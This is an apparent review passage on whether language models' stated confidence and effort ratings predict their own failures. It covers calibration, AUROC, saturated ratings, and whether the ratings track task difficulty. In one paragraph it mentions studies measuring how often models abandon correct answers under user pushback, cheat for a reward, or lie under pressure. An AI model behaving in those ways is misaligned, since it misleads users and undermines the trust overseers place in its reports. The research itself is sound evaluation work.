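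The evidence for this pattern is weak. Claude's 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and none of the differences is significant. The agreement among three models is only mildly suggestive, especially since they worked on the same tasks. With 22 successes, even Gemini's rise from 0.49 to 0.64 during the attempt could be chance. The table does show that no estimate at any stage separated successes from failures well.

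Confidence usually fell during the work, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude's average estimate went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%. It fell by 46 points on the tasks Claude went on to solve and by 38 points on those it failed. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21 because the estimates moved closer to its low success rate, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. The difference from the Sonnet results may be due to the models, the harder tasks or the method. A separate copy asked to look for "signs of confusion" in unfinished work has more reason to be pessimistic than a model describing its own progress.

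Hunting for bugs also reduced overconfidence. It lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad changes (11 and 12 points), so AUROC did not improve. Refitting GPT's ordinary estimates with a logistic regression reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt, but giving every change a probability near 35% would do about as well as the regression. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on bad changes than on good ones, and their AUROC rose by nine and six points, respectively, though neither gain was significant. Each bug hunt cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

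SWE-bench Pro has since turned out to have faulty marks too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, and others let incomplete work pass. If 20% of the marked failures and 10% of the marked successes were wrong, GPT's AUROC of 0.62 before the attempt would correspond to a true value of 0.67, while Gemini's 0.51 in ordinary review would not change. GPT's true success rate would be about 45% instead of 35%, still well below the 73% that its reviewers predicted on average.

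### The newest models tested

The contract experiment and the step-by-step ratings cover models up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the study of coding agents extends to the models released just after them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models over a longer period, from early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. They asked for confidence only after the models finished their tasks, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. It is unknown how well later models predict their own failures in any of these designs.

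Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rising accuracy alone could explain the better calibration, because high ratings are less overconfident when a model succeeds more often. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI.

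The AUROC formula that Rabanser and colleagues give does not count ties, unlike the definition used so far. If they used this formula, a model that gave every task the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5. Models that use only a few round numbers would then look worse than they do in other studies.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

These models all gave ratings without being specially trained to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, a small model from an older generation, to state at every step how likely it was to eventually succeed. The reward for a stated probability c was one minus the Brier score, or 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

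In the first part of the study, the model learned from recordings of earlier attempts in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Hathidara pooled the steps of all attempts and computed the AUROC for predicting the final outcome. The table compares the ratings with a predictor based only on how many steps the agent has taken and how much it has written.

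| | Untrained rating | Trained rating | Steps and length only | Trained rating, steps and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training improved the ratings in all three, but in two of them the number of steps taken still predicted failure better than the trained rating did. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so reaching a late step is itself evidence of failure. The last column shows that after removing the effect of steps and length, the trained ratings still carried some information, while the untrained ratings carried hardly any.

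In the second part, the model learned from its own live attempts at the household chores, six per task. Four versions of the reward raised AUROC over the first three steps by 5 to 10 points, while rewarding only the correct format raised it by 2. Hathidara also found that the model was much better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail than at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Such a rating can help an operator decide which tasks to hand over, but it is of little use for deciding whether to stop an attempt already under way.

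*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests a method that keeps an agent's stated doubts in its memory while it works. The paper reports that agents using this method had better calibration and higher AUROC than ordinary agents, which often failed to detect their own errors as they built up.

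## Ceiling effects and the stability of the ratings

A rating can have an AUROC above 0.5 and still be unfit to use. If nearly all answers get the same rating, the operator cannot set a cut-off that separates them. If the ratings change when the prompt asks for words instead of numbers, a cut-off chosen with one prompt will fail with another.

### Seven small models near 100%

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Each model answered the same 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of a model's ratings were 95% or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%.

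Cacioli then applied a validity screen adapted from personality tests, which psychologists check for careless or uniform answering before interpreting the scores. The screen divides the ratings at 50%. A model fails if more than 95% of its ratings fall on one side of that line, or if at least 95% of its wrong answers are rated on the high side. All seven models failed. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50%, and the other five rated 94.9% to 98.6% of their wrong answers at 50% or more. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, each model got the same result on both halves.

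Yet all seven models had AUROCs above chance, from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli still considers the ratings invalid as measurements because a few ratings below the ceiling produce the ranking, and an operator can't act on a rating that is the same for nearly every answer.

### How a ceiling limits AUROC

Suppose a model gives the top rating to all its right answers and to most of its wrong ones, but a lower rating to a share r of the wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the lower rating with probability r. Otherwise the two tie, which counts half:

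AUROC = r + ½(1 − r) = 0.5 + r/2

If a model uses only two ratings and gives the lower one to 10% of its wrong answers (r = 0.10) and none of its right answers, AUROC is 0.55. This is better than chance, but the other 90% of its errors get the same rating as its correct answers. If a share s of the right answers also gets the lower rating, AUROC falls to 0.5 + (r − s)/2.

A ceiling can also hide how well the underlying signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and a rating has an AUROC of 0.72, with normal distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers. If the top 90% of the ratings become one value and the bottom 10% another, about 16% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones get the lower value, and AUROC drops to 0.56. A low AUROC for a saturated rating therefore shows that the rating contains little information about the model's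 errors, but the model itself may have more.

### A rare low rating as an alarm

One objection to Cacioli's verdict is that a low rating may be useful because it is rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model gives low ratings to 30 of them and to none of the right answers. AUROC is only 0.55, but an operator who checks those 30 answers finds 30 errors, whereas 30 random checks would find about nine. The low ratings are therefore useful, although the operator can't treat the other 970 answers as safe, since 270 of them are wrong.

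The value of a low rating as an alarm depends heavily on false alarms, which barely affect AUROC here. If 2% of the right answers also get a low rating, AUROC falls from 0.55 to 0.54, while the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 100% to 68%. Cacioli does not report how many right answers were rated below 50%, so it is unclear whether the low ratings in this experiment would make a good alarm. For the five models that used the lower half of the scale, a cut-off at 50% would catch only between 1.4% and 5.1% of wrong answers.

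The screen could reject ratings that predict failure very well. If a model gets 97% of its answers right and rates only the other 3% below 50%, its AUROC is 1, but it would fail the screen because 97% of its ratings are on the same side of 50%. That did not happen with these trivia questions, which the models often got wrong, but the screen is unsuitable for a strong model on easy tasks.

Dividing the ratings at 50% also ignores any difference between 80% and 95%. A constant rating has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the lowest in the study was 0.527, so even the two models that never went below 50% varied their ratings, although Cacioli describes their output as a constant. In Cacioli's earlier validation of the screen, models that failed it had an average AUROC of 0.357 and models that passed averaged 0.624. The range of AUROCs among the failing models here includes that passing average. The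 screen's verdict is sound for an operator who planned to flag everything below 50%, but less sound for one willing to look for a better cut-off.

### Clustered ratings in larger models

The seven models are small and answered only trivia questions, but larger models' ratings also cluster on a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. Gemini gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those.

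Dai and Wang nevertheless report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, which would be good evidence that clustered ratings remain useful. However, the figure for Gemini conflicts with their other results. On the mathematics problems, Gemini got 75% right overall and gave a rating of 100 to 69% of its answers, 79% of which were right. It follows that about 42% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones had ratings below 100. Even if every one of those wrong answers had a lower rating than every right answer, AUROC could only reach

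0.42 + ½ × 0.58 × 0.73 = 0.63

The same calculation gives limits of 0.59 and 0.64 for the other two sets of questions, yet the reported average is 0.79. The smaller Qwen model's AUROC also exceeds its limit. Until someone resolves the conflict, readers can't use these AUROCs to judge how useful a clustered rating is.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale. Their main score compares how many right and wrong answers have ratings above a cut-off 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. They then divide the result by a second figure to adjust for task difficulty. The adjusted score, averaged over the six models and a smaller Llama, was 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.77 on 0 to 10, 0.82 on 0 to 20 and 0.76 on 0 to 100. They recommend the 0 to 20 scale. The ten-point scale that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used seems to work no worse than percentages.

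When the scale ran from 60 to 100, every model's score fell, with GPT-5.2's dropping from 0.92 to 0.69. The fixed cut-off may explain part of the drop. GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, is above the 90% cut-off on a scale of 0 to 100 but below it on a scale of 60 to 100, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. A model that gave identical numbers on both scales would therefore have the same AUROC but a different score. The same problem could also affect the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale, and Dai and Wang don't report the AUROCs for the alternative scales that would be needed to rule it out.

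The evidence that models tend to give round numbers doesn't depend on this score. On a scale of 0 to 73, where about a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five, the models chose multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time. On a scale of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, so using an unusual scale to counter this tendency may produce invalid ratings instead.

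Replacing numbers with words can also cause problems. When Cacioli used ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy on the trivia questions fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% for five of the seven models. The prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but none to answer the question, so many models may have replied with only a class. Cacioli therefore attributes the drop to this prompt, not to verbal classes in general.

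### Ties and agreement between prompts

When many ratings are tied, the Spearman correlation between the old and new ratings is an unreliable test of whether a new prompt preserves them. Suppose a model gives 97 of 100 answers a 9 and the other three an 8 under each prompt. If the same three answers get the 8 both times, the correlation is 1. If three different answers get it the second time, the correlation is −0.03, although 94 ratings are identical and the other six differ by only one point. If every answer gets a 9, the correlation is undefined.

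Ties also distort the comparison between Spearman correlation and AUROC. In the alarm example with 30 low ratings, all on wrong answers, the Spearman correlation with correctness is 0.27, but AUROC is only 0.55. Untied ratings with the same AUROC would have a correlation of about 0.08. Spearman correlation divides by the spread of the ranks, and ties shrink that spread, so a saturated rating can look better on Spearman than on AUROC.

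Bhattacharyya and colleagues give ties as their reason for comparing prompts with the intra-class correlation instead. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between prompts + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that both prompts give every answer the same rating. If one prompt lowered every rating by a point, the Spearman correlation would still be 1, but the ICC would be lower. Saturation still affects the ICC, though. In the example with three different 8s, the ICC is also −0.03 because the ratings hardly vary between answers.

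The researchers ran two checks on four models and a small group of Standard tasks. In one, they replaced the numbers with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent" and converted the replies back to numbers. In the other, they asked for one rating at a time instead of all seven together.

| ICC | Confidence, words against numbers | Effort, words against numbers | Confidence, alone against together | Effort, alone against together |
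|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

These figures are too high for the models to be producing numbers at random. They also suggest that confidence was not completely saturated on these tasks, since a rating that hardly varies would be unlikely to reach an ICC of 0.9. The affective ratings changed more between words and numbers, with self-esteem at only 0.55 to 0.61.

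Effort is no more stable than confidence overall, and for GPT it is clearly less stable when the scale changes from numbers to words. An operator who chose a cut-off for GPT's effort ratings on the numerical scale should choose a new one after switching to phrases. It is unclear whether the switch would also make errors harder to find, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not report the AUROC of the verbal ratings. The ICC can't settle this, since the conversion treats the ten phrases as equally spaced, and a general shift in the converted ratings would lower the ICC but leave the AUROC unchanged.

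Stability between prompts is also hard to interpret. The model solved each task again with every new prompt, so the two ratings in a pair may belong to different answers. A rating that depended only on the question, and not on whether the answer was right, would do very well in both checks.

### Two factors, or one

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked whether the seven ratings measure different things. They used factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. They kept only factors that explained more variation than factors found in random data, and they allowed the factors to correlate.

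For most of the larger models, including GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, two factors were enough to account for the seven ratings. The first covered the competence ratings (confidence, ability, understanding and effort), and the second covered pleasantness, goals and self-esteem. As expected, effort moved in the opposite direction to the other three competence ratings. In GPT-OSS 20B and the larger Qwen reasoning model, all seven ratings formed a single factor, but effort was still reversed.

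The ratings from the smallest models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and the two versions of Qwen 3 4B, also formed a single factor, but effort no longer loaded in the reverse direction. These models may tend to give high numbers to some tasks and low numbers to others, whatever the question, which would make it risky to reverse the effort scale, as the scoring does. Even so, the study's calibration figures show that effort sometimes remained predictive. On Standard tasks, its resolution was 0.028 for the instruct version of Qwen 3 4B, compared with 0.000 for confidence. Ratings can therefore predict failure without a tidy factor structure, and having one doesn't guarantee that they will. An operator with a small model should check the direction of effort on marked answers before relying on it.

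### Does effort predict better because it varies more?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort ratings vary substantially more than confidence and ability ratings. This could explain part of effort's advantage, since a rating with fewer ties can put more pairs in the right order. The larger instruct version of Qwen 3, where effort had its biggest lead over confidence, fits this explanation. On Hard tasks, its effort ratings had a resolution of 0.055, while its confidence ratings had a resolution of 0.000. Gemini's confidence ratings also had a resolution of 0.000 on Standard tasks, compared with 0.010 for its effort ratings.

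However, more variation in the ratings doesn't help if it is noise. Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 general-knowledge questions and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a higher temperature, the confidence ratings were spread over more numbers but separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with the score falling from 0.94 to 0.91. The smaller GPT-5.2 model in the seven-rating study is a further reason for doubt, because its confidence ratings predicted failure better than its effort ratings in all five ways of sorting the tasks.

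If the spread of the ratings is what matters, a better confidence prompt might close the gap. The elaborate prompts that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried did not close it for the open models, but the researchers had not chosen them to spread the ratings out. One could test this more directly, without collecting new answers, by sorting each model's answers by effort, merging neighbouring effort ratings until the groups match the sizes of the confidence groups, and recomputing the AUROC. Both ratings would then have the same number of ties, so any remaining lead for effort would have to come from ordering the answers better.

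## Do the ratings reflect the model or the difficulty of the task?

A model might rate its effort at 8 because it kept making mistakes in its working. It might also give an 8 to every question that looks like olympiad mathematics, because it learned from its training text that language models do badly on such questions. Both kinds of rating would predict failure, but the second would not depend on the answer the model gave.

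### Two tasks with one rating each

Suppose a model works on two invented tasks and gives every answer within a task the same effort rating.

| | Effort rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Task B | 8 | 10 | 90 |

Within each task, every pair of answers ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and the rating can't help anyone find the wrong answers. Pooling the tasks gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, which make 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the correct answer comes from A and the wrong one from B, so the correct answer has the lower effort. In 100 pairs, the correct answer has the higher effort. The remaining 1,800 pairs each come from a single task and tie. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

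The more tasks a study pools, the less its AUROC depends on comparisons within a task. Based on Bhattacharyya and colleagues' item counts, about 10% of the pairs in their Hard set and about 4% in their Standard set compare two answers to the same task. If a rating's AUROC within tasks rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and the comparisons between tasks didn't change, its pooled AUROC on the Hard set would rise by only about 0.02.

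Questions within a task also differ in difficulty. The competition programming problems, for example, range from easy to hard. An AUROC above 0.5 on a single task may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the model noticing its own mistakes. Separating the two requires comparing several attempts by the same model at the same question. Hathidara's work on training agents came close to making this comparison, and found that the ratings predicted failure much better between tasks than within them.

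### Which results mix tasks

Most of the seven-rating study's results pool tasks. The main comparison of effort and ability with confidence, the classifiers, and the calibration figures all pool every item in a set. The results by domain and task type pool smaller groups of items.

One of the study's analyses suggests that pooling tasks matters. For each model and domain, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between tasks and how well each rating predicted failure. The Spearman correlation between these two measures was 0.47 to 0.54 for the four competence ratings, so the ratings tended to predict failure better where tasks differed more in difficulty. The researchers see this as a strength, since real requests also vary in difficulty. But we would also expect this pattern if the ratings mainly separated easy tasks from hard ones.

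The regressions on task type are the main exception, because they use a separate AUROC for each model on each task. On conceptual tasks, the estimated AUROC is about 0.69 for Claude and about 0.60 for the 4-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen 3. Both are for the best of seven ratings, so the small Qwen model's result could be due to chance. Claude's is harder to attribute to chance, but Claude may just be good at spotting the harder questions within a task.

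### The length of the question and the answer

Long prompts and responses may make a task seem harder, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether the ratings merely followed length. On Standard tasks, effort ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.29 with prompt length and 0.14 with response length. On Hard tasks, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.10.

They then fitted a logistic regression for each model, predicting success on each item from prompt length, response length and one rating. Effort remained a significant predictor for all twelve models on both Standard and Hard tasks. On Standard tasks, its average coefficient was −0.74 per standard deviation, so at the same prompt and response lengths, the odds of success were roughly half as high when reported effort was one standard deviation higher. Confidence and ability remained significant for most models on Standard tasks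 and for all twelve on Hard tasks.

Length alone therefore doesn't explain why the ratings predict failure. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a one-sentence question from Humanity's Last Exam may be too hard for nearly every model. The regression also doesn't control for which task an item comes from. If tasks A and B had prompts and answers of the same length, controlling for length would not weaken the link between their effort ratings and failure.

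### Difficulty as another model judges it

For a stricter check, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve models, rate from 1 to 10 how easy a typical language model would find each question. In a separate run, it rated how easy a typical college graduate would find each one. The researchers then replaced the lengths in the regression with Claude's ratings and tested whether the models' own ratings still added predictive power.

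On Standard tasks, effort, ability and confidence all stayed significant in most models. On Hard tasks, only ability stayed significant in most models whichever of Opus's ratings the regression included. Effort was significant in only six of the twelve models when the regression included difficulty for a graduate, with or without difficulty for a language model. Confidence was significant in six when the regression included only difficulty for a language model, but in most when it included both ratings. Adding a control should not normally make a predictor significant in more models, so these differences probably come from one or two models near the significance threshold.

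The size of each rating's contribution is more informative than the count. The table shows the average increase in pseudo-R², the measure of fit from the section on classifiers, from adding each rating to a regression that already contains either both lengths or both of Opus's difficulty ratings.

| | Standard, after length | Standard, after difficulty | Hard, after length | Hard, after difficulty |
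|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.0075 | 0.083 | 0.0059 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.0077 | 0.072 | 0.0092 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.0098 | 0.067 | 0.0099 |

Effort contributes over 90% less once the regression accounts for how hard the question is for Opus, and it no longer contributes more than confidence. The remaining contribution is small, even where it is statistically significant. When half the answers are wrong, an increase of 0.0075 raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 0.550 to about 0.553.

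I think this is the study's strongest evidence that effort ratings mostly reflect task difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put more weight on the ratings having kept some predictive value, and they have a point, because the control is strict. If a model correctly predicts that it can't do a certain kind of integral, and Opus marks those integrals as hard, the regression attributes none of that predictive value to the model's rating, however the model arrived at it.

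The control for difficulty is also imperfect, in a way that favours the models' own ratings. Opus is a single model rating difficulty in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and it will misjudge some questions. A model's own rating can then improve the fit by correcting for Opus's error about how hard a question is for everyone, without reflecting anything about the model that gave it. The researchers acknowledge that one model's ratings may not capture true difficulty, and suggest combining several raters or asking people. They do not report how well Opus's ratings alone predict failure, which an operator would want to compare with the models' own ratings.

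### Larger models report less effort

Larger models tended to report less effort than smaller ones, which we wouldn't expect if the ratings depended only on the question. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between model size and average reported effort of −0.45 on Standard tasks and −0.25 on Hard ones. For confidence, the correlations were 0.25 and −0.08. The researchers interpret the effort result as a sign that the rating depends on both the model and the task.

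However, larger models may simply use the scale differently. Self-esteem was the rating most strongly related to size, at −0.54 and −0.47, with larger models reporting less of it, but that doesn't suggest they are less able. It would be more telling if a larger model's reported effort fell most on the tasks where its accuracy had risen most, but the study doesn't report whether this happened.

The models also agree closely on which tasks take effort. The researchers ranked the tasks by each model's average rating and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. For effort, W was 0.83 on Standard tasks and 0.81 on Hard tasks. For confidence, it was 0.57 on Standard tasks and 0.58 on Hard tasks. With twelve models, a W of 0.83 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models.

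This agreement fits the idea that effort ratings follow a common notion of difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention that explanation but pursue another, that effort ratings vary more between tasks and so rank them more reliably. Both explanations can be true. Models with perfect self-knowledge would also agree if they all struggled with the same tasks, so a high W doesn't show whether the ratings reflect the model or the difficulty of the task.

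### Reported effort and actual computation

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, apart from some extra for longer texts. An instruct model that gives a one-word answer therefore does about as much computation on a hard question as on an easy one of the same length. It can do more only by writing more, for instance by including its working in the answer. Yet the model in which reported effort most outperformed confidence at predicting failure was an instruct model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Since reported effort is also only weakly related to response length, the ratings can hardly be a record of work done, even though the model is prompted to rate how much effort it expended.

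Reasoning models vary how much work they do, and their developers count and bill for the reasoning tokens. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared reported effort with response length but not with the number of reasoning tokens, and no other group seems to have published that comparison. The comparison would be most informative across repeated attempts at the same question. If reported effort rose and fell with the number of tokens used, it would have to reflect something about the attempt, because the question would be the same.

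The length of an attempt predicted failure better than trained ratings did in two of Hathidara's three environments, so an operator who can see the token count should also test it as a predictor before asking for a rating.

### Asking someone else

If a model has access to information about itself that an outsider can't see, it should predict its own failures better than another model given the same other information. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine sets of tests and twelve model set-ups from six companies. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

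The models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, rather than rating single answers. In one test, they predicted how often they would drop a correct answer when a user disagreed, for each of the school and university subjects in the MMLU exam collection. Other tests covered behaviours such as discrimination, cheating for a reward and lying under pressure. Only the Capability test, in which the model predicted its accuracy in each subject, concerned failure in the sense that matters to an operator.

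The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over the models. Some predictors had only a description of the situation, while others saw the exact test questions.

| Source of the prediction | All nine tests | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Other models on themselves, from a description | 0.10 | −0.04 |
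| The model on itself, with the questions | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the questions | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, with the questions | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Seeing the questions made the model's predictions considerably more accurate, but its predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about AI agents in general. The best predictor of a model's accuracy in a subject was how other models had done in it.

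Other models' predictions have an unfair advantage in this table because each of their figures uses an average of several predictions, which reduces noise. In a one-to-one comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted another model's. The ordinary correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 over all the tests, and 0.43 and 0.40 for accuracy by subject.

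Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a model, because mostly the same subjects were hard for every model. The accuracy results can therefore barely distinguish a model that knows its own weaknesses perfectly from one that knows only which subjects are hard for models in general. The negative result is more informative for the tests of agents' behaviour, where the models differed far more, but those tests provide little evidence about wrong answers.

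The researchers also gave six smaller models a description and had them predict their own and each other's accuracy, with each model identified by name. The correlation between predictions and actual results averaged 0.16 when models predicted their own results and 0.15 when they predicted another model's. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's results better than Llama did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with Llama's 0.07.

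When the six models saw the questions, they at first seemed better at predicting their own accuracy (0.41) than each other's (0.21). But a model's predictions about another model matched the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the other model's. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model starts to solve a question as it reads it, and that how well this goes affects its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. The prediction would then contain real information about the model making it, but that model couldn't separate this information from the difficulty of the question. The models' advantage in predicting themselves nearly vanished on the data held back for the final test, so it may not be real.

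These results concern predictions for groups of questions, made without seeing any answers. A rating given after an answer could still depend on that answer.

### Reading the reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied where such a rating comes from. They gave 270 open questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and controlled how long it reasoned before stating its answer and its confidence. When the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

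Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.72 with about 200 tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with much longer reasoning. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%. The questions were the same in both conditions, so something in the reasoning, rather than a quick impression of the question, made the ratings better.

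Without reasoning, the ratings' AUROC was 0.66 on factual questions and 0.59 on mathematics, but only 0.56 when the two were pooled. The pooled figure was lower because the ratings were at about chance in distinguishing a right answer to one kind of question from a wrong answer to the other. The model got 51% of the factual questions right and 27% of the mathematics, but its confidence evidently didn't reflect the gap. So a model doesn't always recognise a hard kind of question, at least when it has to answer at once.

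Podolak and Verma then gave R1's reasoning to a separate model and asked it to predict R1's final answer and confidence. The second model's confidence ratings were very similar to R1's and just as reliable. Podolak and Verma conclude that R1's rating may only summarise the alternatives it considered in its reasoning, and that R1 has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since a model may contain information about its errors that its ratings don't reflect.

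A rating can reflect what the model did in a particular attempt, and not only the task's difficulty, without depending on information that only the model has. An operator who can see the model's reasoning can have another model read it and give the rating. But if the developer hides the reasoning, asking the model itself may be the only way to learn what it contains.

### Tests that need no rating

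Christopher Ackerman studied models' behavior instead of asking them for ratings. In his Delegate Game, which *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes in detail, a model first answers a set of hard questions. It then sees the questions again as part of a team, and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible, so a model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

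Eight of eleven models raised their accuracy this way on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA, but only two did on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Accuracy also depends on how readily a model delegates, so Ackerman computed the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly before. The highest correlation was 0.32, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66 if the model delegates as many questions as it gets wrong. This is close to the middling figures for ratings.

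Even this may overstate the models' self-knowledge, because they can use cues such as the length of the question. Ackerman therefore added several such cues to a regression that predicted the choice to delegate. Whether a model had answered a question correctly earlier still predicted its choice on all four sets of questions for five models: Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. But the regression controls only for the cues included in it, and the models did appear to use outward signs of difficulty, even misleading ones. In the fuller paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Ackerman concludes that recent models can detect and act on an internal signal of confidence, but that the ability is "quite limited and context-dependent".

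Another of Ackerman's tests, the Second Chance Game, is harder to pass by judging a question's difficulty. Ackerman showed the models a multiple-choice question they had already answered, without their earlier answer, and told them that the answer was wrong and that they must choose a different one. To do this, a model has to predict what it would have answered. As a comparison, Ackerman told the models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again.

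Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. When the four models with available token probabilities changed an answer, they moved to their original second choice 44% to 73% of the time, so they weren't picking at random. Two of the four, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, also became less certain overall, so they may have succeeded by making their choices noisier. The interim report calls the success limited. The later paper finds some of the results hard to explain unless the models can anticipate their own answers, though a model could do that without knowing whether those answers are right.

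None of these experiments compares a model's rating of its finished answer with another model's rating of the same answer. The seven-rating data would allow something close to that without new data collection, since all twelve models answered the same questions. One could compute how well one model's effort ratings predict another model's failures. If GPT's effort ratings predicted Claude's failures as well as Claude's own ratings did, there would be little reason to think that Claude's ratings reflected its own performance.

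### What a difficulty signal is worth

Ratings can save an operator work even though they give no information about any particular answer, so the operator may not care what they reflect. In the invented example, half of the 200 answers are wrong. If the operator sends every answer with an effort rating of 8 to an expert, the expert finds 90 errors in 100 checks, and only 10% of the remaining answers are wrong.

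The effort rating is useful as a signal of difficulty only when the operator doesn't already know which task each question belongs to. A firm that runs one kind of task, or labels its requests by type, can grade a sample of each type and get the same information from the success rates. A firm without such labels could have another model rate difficulty, as Opus did, but that takes a second call for each question, while the effort rating comes with the answer.

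A shared sense of difficulty is less useful for choosing between models. If two similar models both report high effort on the same questions, their ratings don't show which one to use. That shared sense may also go out of date. A new version of a model may learn to do task B well but still rate it at 8, because much of its training text describes older models that couldn't. The operator would then keep paying an expert to check mostly correct answers, and would discover this only by marking a new batch.

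## Stated ratings compared with signals inside the model

Podolak and Verma concluded that DeepSeek R1 has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty, but they looked only at the text it wrote. Researchers who can read a model's internal numbers can check whether they contain information about its failures that its stated rating doesn't reflect. If they do, the operator of an open model could read that information directly instead of using the rating, or a developer could train the model to report it. In all the studies that make this comparison, researchers asked models to rate their confidence, but not their effort or ability.

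### Answer probabilities and linear probes

Multiple-choice questions offer the simplest internal signal. Just before the model writes its answer, it computes a probability for each option's label, and the probability of the label it picks can serve as a measure of confidence. These probabilities are often far too close to 100%, so researchers rescale them. The model computes a raw score z for each option, and its probability is

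p(option) = e^(z/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all options)

τ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Researchers choose the τ that brings the probabilities closest to the success rates on a separate set of graded questions.

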